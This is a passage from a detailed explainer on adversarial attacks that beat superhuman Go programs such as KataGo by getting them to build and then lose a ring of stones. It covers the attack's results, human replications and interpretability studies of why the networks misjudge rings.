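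Wang and colleagues also prevented the passing attack with a simple patch that prohibits KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The patched program was roughly as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

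The patch introduced a new flaw. Sometimes two opposing groups reach a standoff, called a seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patch often prevents KataGo from passing. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained an adversary from an early KataGo network. The adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched program, but it lost to the original. The researchers therefore had to test any later attack against the unpatched KataGo as well.

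### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a large group whose stones form a ring around other stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and all 1,000 against the unpatched version. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it well above human strength, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched version and 97.3 per cent against the original, so its success does not depend on the patch. It also won most of its games when KataGo used far more search. These wins do not depend on a disputed scoring rule, because the adversary captures KataGo's stones.

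| | Passing adversary | Cyclic adversary | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Training computation (days on one V100 graphics processor) | 20 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
| Wins against KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% | |

The cyclic adversary needed about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation but less than 2 per cent as many games. Most of that computation was used late in training, when every game required the victim to search deeply. Before then, a version that had used 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation already won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. In January 2023, Wang and colleagues had reported a win rate of just over 77 per cent against KataGo at superhuman settings, which they later raised by training against victims that searched more.

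The attack tends to win or lose by a large margin. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, lists ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The losses are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture and has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

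Two further results suggest that the cyclic adversary wins because of the ring. Both adversaries also trained on smaller boards, but the cyclic adversary wins only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the only sizes on which it builds rings. The simple scripts almost never beat the patched KataGo, even when KataGo plays without search, so strange play alone is not enough to win.

### One game, move by move

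An expert player on the team annotated a game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White.

By move 9, the adversary has played several poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90 per cent. This is reasonable, since a strong human would also have a large advantage from this position.

At move 20, the adversary starts to build a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary mostly plays near the edge, on the second and third lines, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The annotator suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many of the adversary's moves there and usually be right.

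At move 74, the adversary begins to use its apparently dead stones as part of an encirclement. KataGo has good reason to surround these stones, and as it does, its own stones join into a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary gradually closes in on this ring from the other side, while KataGo's lead still looks overwhelming.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily. The annotator says any human who normally played at KataGo's level would find the saving moves trivial, and that someone with a few months' experience might find them. KataGo plays elsewhere instead, and after the adversary's move 189 it can no longer save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves.

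In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The estimate is still high while KataGo has time to save the ring, which suggests that KataGo is misjudging the position rather than pursuing a goal other than winning.

Wang and colleagues also measured KataGo's errors over many games at 4,096 visits. They used the cross-entropy from KataGo's training, which for a single game is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A prediction of 50 per cent gives a cross-entropy of about 0.7 whatever the result. If KataGo predicts a 99 per cent chance that it will win, the cross-entropy is 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's cross-entropy stayed well above its self-play level for most of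 the game, and came close to that level only around 40 to 50 moves before the end.

The collapse is sometimes erratic. In one randomly selected game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over a ko, a position where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. It made some of these mistakes because its search assumed that KataGo would keep ignoring the threat, so it delayed the capture when KataGo was actually searching and about to defend. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding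 stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but players with a large lead also make such moves to finish a game safely, so these wins are poor evidence that it evaluated the ring correctly.

### How the attack developed

The adversary started using rings only later in training. The expert looked at games from about ten stages of training, with five games at each stage against each of four victims. The victims were an early KataGo network, a later one and the strongest one, all without search, and the strongest one with 4,096 visits. The explanations below are the expert's interpretation of a small sample of games, and Wang and colleagues did not test them by experiment.

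At first, the adversary beat only the early network. The expert could not describe a strategy behind its play, and it usually won by capturing stones that KataGo could have saved until the last moment. The early network seemed to have trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat the two later networks when they played without search, and it now had a recognisable plan. It let KataGo build a very large group with few liberties, and surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo then often filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected, and the adversary captured the whole group. The group was sometimes a ring, but more often not. The adversary won almost no games this way against KataGo with 4,096 visits, probably because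 the capture came so soon after the decisive mistake that even a moderate search could find it.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when it started to build rings that it could not capture until several moves after KataGo's last chance to save them. In all the successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits, this gap seemed to be at least three moves. The adversary therefore first learned to exploit a weakness in the network's evaluation, and then a form of that weakness that the search would not reach.

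The adversary had been beating the early network regularly, but its win rate against that network fell as its attack became more sophisticated, at about the time it learned to beat the stronger networks. The expert doubts that the early network evaluated the new positions any more accurately. It played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, even when it didn't need them and could have gained more points elsewhere. The adversary's plan gave the early network an enormous lead and many loose stones to capture, and some of those captures happened to save its large group. Human beginners also defend too often, because they cannot tell when a defence is necessary.

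The adversary still won some games against this network, which fits the expert's explanation, because a network that had recognised the trap should have avoided it more reliably. If the explanation is right, a weaker player survived because of a habit that stronger players had dropped as wasteful. An agent's resistance to an attack therefore doesn't prove that it evaluates the position correctly.

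The same comparison shows how specialised each attack is. Attacks that beat the strongest network also worked well on the network from a quarter of the way through training, but not on the early one. Those that beat the early network did not work well on either of the others. As the passing adversary perfected its play against the strongest network, its win rate against the earlier network it had started with fell to about 22 per cent.

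### How weak the adversary is

The novice who beat the cyclic adversary was Tony Wang, one of the researchers. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Wang also won both games against the passing adversary, by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a board with 361 points. The cyclic adversary's low rank on the public server suggests that Wang's wins were not flukes.

These tests put the adversary at a disadvantage because its search modelled its human opponents as KataGo without search, so it prepared for blunders that people don't make. Wang and colleagues think an accurate model would not have helped much, since the adversary also does badly against some KataGo networks that it did not train to beat. Even so, the novice's wins are better evidence of how badly the whole system plays against anyone but its victim than of what its network has learned about Go.

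Ordinary Go programs get steadily stronger as they search more, but the adversary does not. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and more did not help and may have hurt. Its success seems to depend on predicting what KataGo will do in a certain kind of position, and further search does little to improve that prediction.

### A similar attack on AlphaZero

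A separate team developed almost the same method at about the same time. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find the best response to a fixed opponent, using a tree search that takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy. They designed the method to work in poker as well, where the search must also estimate which cards the opponent holds. In games small enough for them to calculate the exact best response, their agents came close to it.

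In Go, they attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits. The replica's exploitability is therefore at least 0.80 without search and 0.30 with it, compared with at least 0.94 for KataGo. These are only lower bounds, so they don't show which program is more exploitable.

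This victim's strength is also unclear. The replica had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other programs. They compared it with GnuGo and Pachi, two older Go programs, and the result depended heavily on which one they used and how strong they took it to be. The estimates ranged from 3,174, within roughly the top 300 human players, to 3,813, just below the best human. A chain through earlier versions of AlphaGo put the replica slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2016. Like KataGo's rating, these estimates all depend on strength being transitive. KataGo at 4,096 visits was much further above human level, so its defeat is better evidence that strength at ordinary Go does not protect a program.

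Timbers and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, attribute the weakness to play that differs from the games an agent saw in self-play. Gleave, McLean and colleagues see the two teams' results as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is inherently vulnerable. The results make it unlikely that a peculiarity of KataGo's code causes the problem. But KataGo and the AlphaZero replica learned in very similar ways, so the results are weaker evidence about self-play in general. The replica is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it misjudges rings too.

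## Humans and other Go programs as tests of the same weakness

The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, so its wins might depend on quirks of that program's weights. To check this, Wang and colleagues played it, without further training, against two other open-source programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

Both programs played at high settings. Leela Zero could examine up to 40,000 positions per move. ELF used 80,000 playouts, as it had in its wins over professionals, but with a stronger network. At these settings, each program won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits, which is roughly the threshold of superhuman play.

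These win rates are low, but they are far too high for a player of the adversary's general ability. Under the Elo model, a player who wins a fraction $p$ of games against an opponent has a rating that is lower than the opponent's by

$$400\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.035$ the rating gap is about 576 points. Tony Wang, the novice who beat the adversary, applied this gap to the top-ranked human, then rated 3,828. A player who won 3.5 per cent of games against that person would be rated about 3,250, among the top 250 in the world. ELF is probably stronger than the top-ranked human, so the adversary gets a top professional's results against ELF but loses to a weak amateur. With only five wins, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 per cent, but even 1 per cent would put the adversary only about 800 points below ELF, closer than any novice.

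The adversary won these games by capturing rings, as it does against KataGo. In the two wins over Leela Zero listed on the project's *Transfer* page, it finished with every point on the board.

The test probably understates how vulnerable the two programs are, because the adversary had learned KataGo's habits and its search still predicted KataGo's moves, as it had in the games against people. An experienced Go player who commented on the article by Gleave and colleagues explained why this matters. The attack takes many moves to set up, and an opponent that sees no danger can still ruin it by accident, just by preferring one good move to another. A careful attacker would choose moves that few opponents could disrupt this way, but the adversary leaves openings that KataGo is unlikely to take, and it often blunders even after reaching a winning position. Leela Zero can therefore share KataGo's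 blind spot and still find the right reply by chance. The commenter based this explanation on watching games, and nobody tested it by experiment.

### A human learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied records of the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without computer help. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times.

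Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but had too few points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat this program after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. A human professional who received nine stones would almost never lose to any human or computer.

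Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Wu had trained the new KataGo network for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. The website shows only one example of each win, so these games don't give a win rate. *Human games* reports that Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, so the attack sometimes fails.

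Wang and colleagues describe the method in three steps, all of which appear in the game Pelrine played as White against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

1. **Set up a group for the program to surround.** Pelrine had done this by move 61, towards the top right of the board. The stones with which Leela Zero surrounded the group became the ring.
2. **Surround the ring from outside.** After move 95, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move and tried to enclose the ring instead. The encirclement was complete by move 156, although Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it.
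3. **Make the capture certain before the program defends.** Leela Zero did not react in time. It lost the ring and resigned at move 199.

Meanwhile, the attacker has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post that explains the attack to non-specialists, adds practical advice. The inner group should have barely enough room to live, and the stones around the ring don't need to be alive as long as they keep it shut in. The post recommends going ahead even if a count of liberties suggests the attacker will lose the race to capture, because the program will usually play elsewhere instead of fighting for its ring.

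The attack can succeed without precise play. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many defects at move 141, and the program could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones. It did neither, and lost the ring. The ring can also form without bad play by the program. In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine created a position in which completing the ring was KataGo's best move.

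### Which programs share the weakness

Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, by giving them particular positions and checking their top moves and estimated chances of winning. In the comments on the 2023 post, Wu reports that all three massively misjudge rings, as KataGo does. Wu thinks an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would probably win consistently.

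A video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows two strong Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy, making the same kind of error. Tony Wang cautioned that misjudged test positions do not prove that an attacker can win a whole game, since the attacker must first steer the game into such a position. Wang and colleagues later reported that other people had used the attack to beat FineArt, along with KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF and Sai.

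| Program | Misjudged test positions | Games lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Yes | To the adversary and to humans |
| ELF OpenGo | Yes | To the adversary and to humans |
| FineArt | Yes | To humans |
| Sai | No report | To humans |
| Golaxy | Yes | No details |
| MiniGo | Yes | No report |

The project's *Vision transformer* page also lists Golaxy as vulnerable to the attack, but gives no example game. Most of the human wins come from Go enthusiasts who did not publish win rates, so these wins show that the attack can work but not how reliably.

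### More than a fluke of one network

KataGo's replies change from game to game, so Pelrine had to adapt the attack each time, and it worked even when Pelrine carried it out loosely. A person could hardly reproduce an attack that depended on an exact arrangement of stones that KataGo's network happened to misjudge. The programs must therefore be wrong about a broad class of positions that a Go player can describe in ordinary terms. Tseng, McLean and colleagues also note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that people who understand the attack can easily tell novices how to defend against it.

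Several programs share the weakness, which suggests that the cause is something they have in common. They all learned by self-play and used convolutional networks, which read the board by combining information from neighbouring points. *Vision transformer* describes a program that uses a different kind of network and also loses to the attack, including once when Pelrine used it. That makes self-play a more likely cause. Large rings are seldom in danger in games between strong players, so self-play would rarely correct a network that misjudged them.

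However, these programs are all built in much the same way, and JBXKata005 is a version of KataGo. The shared weakness is therefore good evidence about AlphaZero-style Go programs, but much weaker evidence about agents trained in other ways. Tony Wang mentions two earlier flaws that such programs shared: a complicated opening sequence known as the Flying Dagger, and ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board. Developers had already introduced specific fixes for both.

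Wu's results show that the programs' estimates of positions with rings are wrong even when the programs are only given the position to evaluate. Slack play with a large lead would not explain these errors, although the programs do tend to play slack moves when they are far ahead, which gives the attacker time.

### The objection that anyone could lose this way

The adversary could query KataGo's own network as often as it liked, an advantage no human opponent has. A commenter on the 2023 post compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to learn how to win, and doubted whether someone who won that way would really have beaten Carlsen. If any player would lose to an attacker with this much access, KataGo's defeat may not show that it is unusually weak.

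The post's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers. They cannot memorise every possible game, so the computer's discovery is useful only if they can learn it as an idea and apply it to new positions, and most people would call such an idea a strategy. The author also expected that only a top grandmaster could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo plays ordinary Go no better than a novice.

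The results against other programs also help answer the objection that the attack depended on access to the victim. The adversary had never queried Leela Zero, and Wang and colleagues point out that Pelrine did not need access to a victim's network or a large collection of its games. Access still played a part, because the idea originally came from a search that used KataGo, but the results show that an attacker can find the flaw in one program and use it against another.

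The comparison with Carlsen is unfair to KataGo in one respect, because its weights stay the same from game to game, while a human who kept losing to one plan would try something else. Pelrine's success therefore depends partly on the program not learning from its losses. No one can copy a human player and run the same experiment, so nobody knows whether people have equally simple flaws. The number of queries measures how hard the flaw was to find, but the mistake is still basic enough that a beginner can learn to avoid it.

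One of the researchers recalls that, early in the project, about half the people who offered an opinion thought such a flaw was extremely unlikely to turn up, while the other half thought it obviously existed and wasn't worth demonstrating.

### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

The title of the 2023 post claims that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong amateurs can beat the best ones. Its author had been certain that programs this strong robustly understood liberties and live and dead groups. The author thought KataGo might almost have these concepts, with one or two bugs that some extra training would correct, or might have so many such errors that each repair would leave another to exploit.

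The case for still calling Go programs "superhuman" rests on the difference between average and worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues describe the programs as far beyond humans on average, but consider a program robust only if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. KataGo doesn't meet that standard. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave says the researchers had started to use the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

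A match in July 2026 supports the claim about average play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values that handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo still won the first game, and Shin said afterwards that winning even one would have been difficult. A Hong Kong report, 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), gives Shin an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, which he won by 11.5 points. It describes a contest over territory without fierce fighting, which is very different from Pelrine's attack.

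The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three, while an amateur who knew about rings could give a version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and win. The programs and playing conditions differed, and KataGo had trained on ring positions in the years between, but the contrast still shows how much the result can depend on what the opponent knows. A player's rating depends on the set of opponents it has faced, and the version of KataGo that Pelrine played would have had a much lower rating if all its opponents had known how to attack a ring.

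## Edited positions and activations: what KataGo gets wrong about rings of stones

KataGo's lost games alone cannot show that the ring causes its mistakes. The groups it loses are also very large, with enemy stones both inside and outside, and any of these features might be the cause. Researchers can isolate the ring's effect by editing a position so that the ring no longer closes, keeping everything else that matters the same, and comparing how the network evaluates the two versions.

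### Breaking the ring

Wang and colleagues made three such pairs and had KataGo's networks evaluate them without search.

| Source of the position | Edit | The ring is |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves available | Swap the colours of two adjacent stones | Dead |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | Change the colour of one stone | Dead |
| Adapted from an adversary's game against KataGo | Move one stone by one point | Alive |

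In every pair, the edit doesn't change the stones' liberties, the life or death of each group, or the best next moves. The score also stays the same, except in the position from the researcher's game, where it may change by one point without affecting who wins. But many KataGo networks evaluate the two versions of each dead ring very differently.

Wu made the same kind of comparison in many positions where the adversary had caused KataGo to misjudge a ring. KataGo stopped making the error when the ring was broken, even if the stones inside remained trapped. A crosscut can break the ring this way. In a crosscut, two black and two white stones occupy opposite corners of a small square, so neither colour connects through it. In each of Wu's three example cases, a group surrounds enemy stones. KataGo misjudges the group in case A, where it links back to itself, but has no trouble in cases B and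 C, where it does not. It made no difference whether most of the group's liberties lay outside it or between it and the trapped stones.

These comparisons rule out several other explanations. A broken ring is almost exactly as large as an intact one, has as many liberties and still has enemy stones trapped inside it, so those features are not enough to cause the error. General unfamiliarity, the most likely explanation for the simulated robots' falls, isn't enough either, because the edited board is about as unlike ordinary play as the original. The remaining difference is that the intact ring connects back to itself.

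Edited positions can also mislead KataGo by implying a history that would never happen, because the network's inputs include the locations of the last five moves. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to an experiment by Lan and colleagues (2022), who added two moves to a board and made KataGo play badly when it searched fewer than 50 positions. The edited history implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their third pair by replacing KataGo's last move, which had completed the ring, with a nearby connecting move. They could then edit the ring without changing a recent move.

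KataGo also misjudges some groups that are one stone short of a ring. Wang and colleagues think the network probably still treats these groups as rings, which would make sense because Go players often treat stones as connected if the opponent has no practical way to separate them.

### Counting liberties around a ring

In Wu's explanation, each layer of a convolutional network updates the values at a point using only that point and its eight immediate neighbours, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn each step of the process separately.

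Wu suggests that the network learns to count a long group's liberties by passing partial counts along the stones. A stone might receive a count of three liberties from the stones to its east, add one liberty of its own and pass a count of four to the west. Other channels would carry counts in the opposite direction. The totals are correct if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty reaches each stone by only one route. But if the group forms a ring, the counts can keep travelling round it, and the network adds the same liberties again on every lap.

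To write this down, let $E(s)$ be the set of empty points next to stone $s$. The correct number of liberties is the size of all these sets combined, with each empty point counted once:

$$\Bigl|\bigcup_s E(s)\Bigr|.$$

In the passing method, let $m^{(k)}_{s\to t}$ be the count that stone $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$ at step $k$, starting from zero. Then

$$m^{(k+1)}_{s\to t} = |E(s)| + \sum_{u\neq t} m^{(k)}_{u\to s},$$

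where $u$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $s$. Leaving out $t$ stops a count from going straight back to the stone that sent it. Each stone's estimate is its own liberties plus all the counts that have arrived from its neighbours.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Sixteen black stones form the border of a 5 by 5 square, with white stones trapped inside. Black has five liberties, all outside the square, and each touches a different black stone. White occupies all the remaining points next to the ring. If a white stone replaces a black corner stone that touches no liberty, the other 15 black stones still form one group with five liberties. The white stones inside are still trapped, because the corner touches them only diagonally.

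The table gives the estimate at a black stone that has no liberty of its own.

| Steps of passing | Closed ring | Broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 32 | 20 | 5 |
| 80 | 50 | 5 |

After 16 steps, each of the five liberties has arrived once from each direction, making a count of ten. Every further lap adds another ten. A network with 40 blocks of two convolutions each, such as Leela Zero's, has room for 80 steps. A trained network might stop counting sooner or limit the total, but even one lap would reproduce the pattern in the paired positions, where a small edit greatly changes the evaluation but leaves the real number of liberties unchanged.

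This mechanism would not cause trouble with small rings, such as the stones around a single eye. A few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape, and these rings appear in almost every game, so training corrects any errors.

### Liberties that KataGo does not have to count

KataGo does not have to work out every liberty count itself. Wu gave the network inputs that mark each stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. Ordinary code calculates these inputs, so they are correct for rings too. The example above uses five liberties because KataGo would receive the correct count for a ring with three.

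KataGo often evaluates its position as winning until one move before it loses the ring. By then the ring has very few liberties, and KataGo's inputs mark them, so a simple miscount of liberties is unlikely to fully explain the error.

The network may track something more useful than literal liberties. In a comment on an article about Leela Zero, Wu expects such networks to estimate "fighting liberties", roughly the number of moves the opponent would need to capture a group. If a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move, capturing the group takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. KataGo's inputs do not include that number, and a network estimating it could still count the same fighting liberties repeatedly around a ring.

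Another possibility is that the network miscounts eyes. An earlier version of Wu's hypothesis, posted under the name lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, covers both eyes and liberties. In this version, the network adds them up along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends, but a ring has no ends. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it twice, the group appears to have two. Groups with two eyes are almost always alive in the training games, whatever surrounds them, so this error could outweigh a correct signal that liberties are running out. Wu's tests of several networks suggest that they misjudge eyes on rings in the same way. Wu recommended that researchers study eyes before liberties, because a player only needs to count eyes up to two and the effect of a miscount should be easier to see.

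Rings are also harder to judge because eyes that look false can still keep a ring alive. Go players call an eye false if the opponent can force its owner to fill it by threatening the stones around it. In a position known as a two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that look false, but the stones around each eye are connected through the other side of the ring, so the group is alive. A network that ignored whether a group formed a ring would therefore make mistakes too. As lightvector points out, a network that overcounts would sometimes get these positions right by accident.

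### Earlier weaknesses and hand-coded repairs

Wu had added the liberty inputs because Go networks already had trouble with long groups. Wang and colleagues describe cases where programs failed to detect that they could capture a very large group on their next move, or that the opponent could capture one of theirs. An intermediate human player would have seen these captures. Wu thinks such failures suggest that the networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb instead of one correct method for counting liberties. There are too many combinations of stones for training to correct every rare case.

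Ladders are another long-standing weakness. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group, the group escapes by one move, and the same threat recurs one point further along the diagonal. This continues until the group reaches the edge and dies, or reaches a friendly stone and escapes, often leaving the attacker's stones badly exposed. The players have almost no choice of moves, but the result depends on stones that may be on the other side of the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early, yet *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. According to Wang and colleagues, such errors can persist even with thousands of playouts per move.

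Wu repaired this in KataGo by adding code that works out ladders and gives the network the results as inputs. These mark stones that a player can capture in a ladder, in the current position and the two before it, and moves that would catch the opponent in one. The problem may not have gone away completely, though Wang and colleagues call it solved. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021), a Go player describes a game between KataGo and Leela Zero in which KataGo started a ladder that did not work and detected the failure too late. Later networks repeated the mistake, even with many playouts, although an older one had judged the same ladder correctly. This is only one position, but it suggests that further training can sometimes bring a weakness back.

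Rings would be harder to fix with hand-written code than ladders. Code can follow a simple ladder to the end because each side has only one sensible move at each step. Deciding whether a ring will survive can involve eyes, ko fights and a race against several other groups. KataGo already receives exact liberty counts for rings that are close to capture, but these are not enough. Developers also have to know about a weakness before they can write code for it. Wu knew from test positions that several networks misjudged rings before the adversary exploited this, but Wang and colleagues did not know it when they trained the adversary. The two discoveries were independent, so it is less likely that either the choice of test positions or the adversary's search created the pattern.

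Some of KataGo's weaknesses in constructed positions do not involve rings. Wang and colleagues built a board on which Black has several columns of disconnected stones and can always win. Whenever White plays between two of Black's groups, Black joins them, and otherwise Black joins any other two. Black eventually connects everything and captures a large white group. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black still loses 40 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black must follow the plan perfectly for many moves, and one missed reply loses the game. KataGo can therefore have difficulty with a task that is simple for a human without any sign that it has misunderstood a shape.

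### How much supports Wu's hypothesis

The paired positions are strong evidence that rings cause the error, but weaker evidence that repeated counting is the mechanism. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts Wu's explanation because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, because KataGo succeeds when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. This answers the suggestion that interior liberties are the problem, but any other mechanism that failed specifically on rings would produce the same results.

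Wu also argues that large rings are rare in the training data. Those that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In top professional play, a notable one appears only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A method that works on branching groups would therefore give the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of games. To handle rings, the network would have to keep track of where each count came from or which stones it had already passed. That would use more of its capacity and bring almost no improvement in training.

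Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the broad claim that convolutional networks and scarce data are the main reason for the error, even if some details are wrong. In the same discussion, Wu said there was no explicit evidence or confirmation that the network uses the faulty counting method. The part about scarce data has some support, since KataGo's evaluations of rings started to improve once its training included more of them. Tseng and colleagues found that a program built on a transformer also loses to ring attacks, which counts against the part about convolutions.

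The direction of KataGo's errors could also help test the idea. Repeated counting should make rings look safer than they are, whoever owns them, so KataGo would both neglect to defend its own rings and miss chances to kill its opponent's. A participant in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* saw KataGo leave a large enemy group alone instead of killing it, and called this the opposite mistake. Another replied that the direction mattered little, because a network that has not learned a concept will make errors both ways, as networks do with ladders. But if the enemy group was a ring, Wu's mechanism predicts this mistake too. A position in which KataGo judged a safe ring to be dead would challenge the mechanism more clearly.

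### Inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. They compared nine versions of the network: the one the adversary had trained to beat, four from earlier in training and four from later. Only the last two had trained on extra ring positions.

On the ring from the researcher's game, the networks' activations differed little, relative to their size, up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent network gradually diverged from the version that the adversary had beaten, and the difference was especially large around layers 21 and 22. This suggests that the extra ring positions mostly changed the later stages of the network's processing.

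The old and new networks differed most clearly at layer 26. This layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In two or three of these channels, the numbers differed between the networks across the whole board. The researchers label the two most prominent channels M4 and K15.

The researchers then kept the network the same and compared each ring with its broken version. M4 and K15 again stood out in both pairs with dead rings, and more faintly in the pair with a live ring. In a fourth pair, the ring was already broken and the edit changed only the last move. The two channels did not stand out there, so they do not respond to just any edit.

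The comparison can't establish that these channels contain KataGo's mistaken idea of a ring. If a network evaluates one position as winning and another as losing, some of its later channels have to differ, whatever caused the disagreement. A channel that stores an overall judgment of the game would also likely differ across the whole board. The live ring is slight evidence against this interpretation, because KataGo has a winning position in both versions and the channels still differ. Wang and colleagues warn that the networks start to diverge before layer 26, so M4 and K15 may be affected by the error without being its source.

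A better test would be to run the network on a closed ring while replacing the values in M4 and K15 with those from the broken ring. If the evaluation became correct, those channels would help carry the error to the output. Testing Wu's mechanism would also require, for example, finding channels whose counts increase as information goes round the ring again.

### What later work on game networks adds

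In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) ran this kind of intervention on Leela Zero's reading of ladders. Leela Zero was suitable because its inputs do not include ladders or liberties, so the network has to work them out from the stones. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed by a ladder breaker, a stone in the ladder's path that lets the defender escape. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it.

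Du then ran the network on boards without a breaker while copying in selected activations from the matching boards with one. The effect of a copied part is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{copied}}-\log p_{\text{none}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{none}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of continuing the ladder in each condition. A value of 0 means that the copied part made no difference, and 1 means that it accounted for the whole change. Copying one channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent.

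This is much stronger evidence than a difference in activations, because when Du changed the channel, the network's choice also changed. But channel 118 does not represent ladders in general. It hardly changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. It also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and other parts of the network appear to cover the rest. Leela Zero evaluated ladders less accurately when their starting length was unusually short or long, perhaps because players rarely play long ladders out. A network can therefore read ordinary ladders well by combining several specialised parts, without one concept that covers every case.

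Du did not study ring attacks, and a group that looked at liberty counting made little progress. Du thought it would probably not be very difficult for researchers to get a rough idea of why the ring attack works, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of Wu's mechanism.

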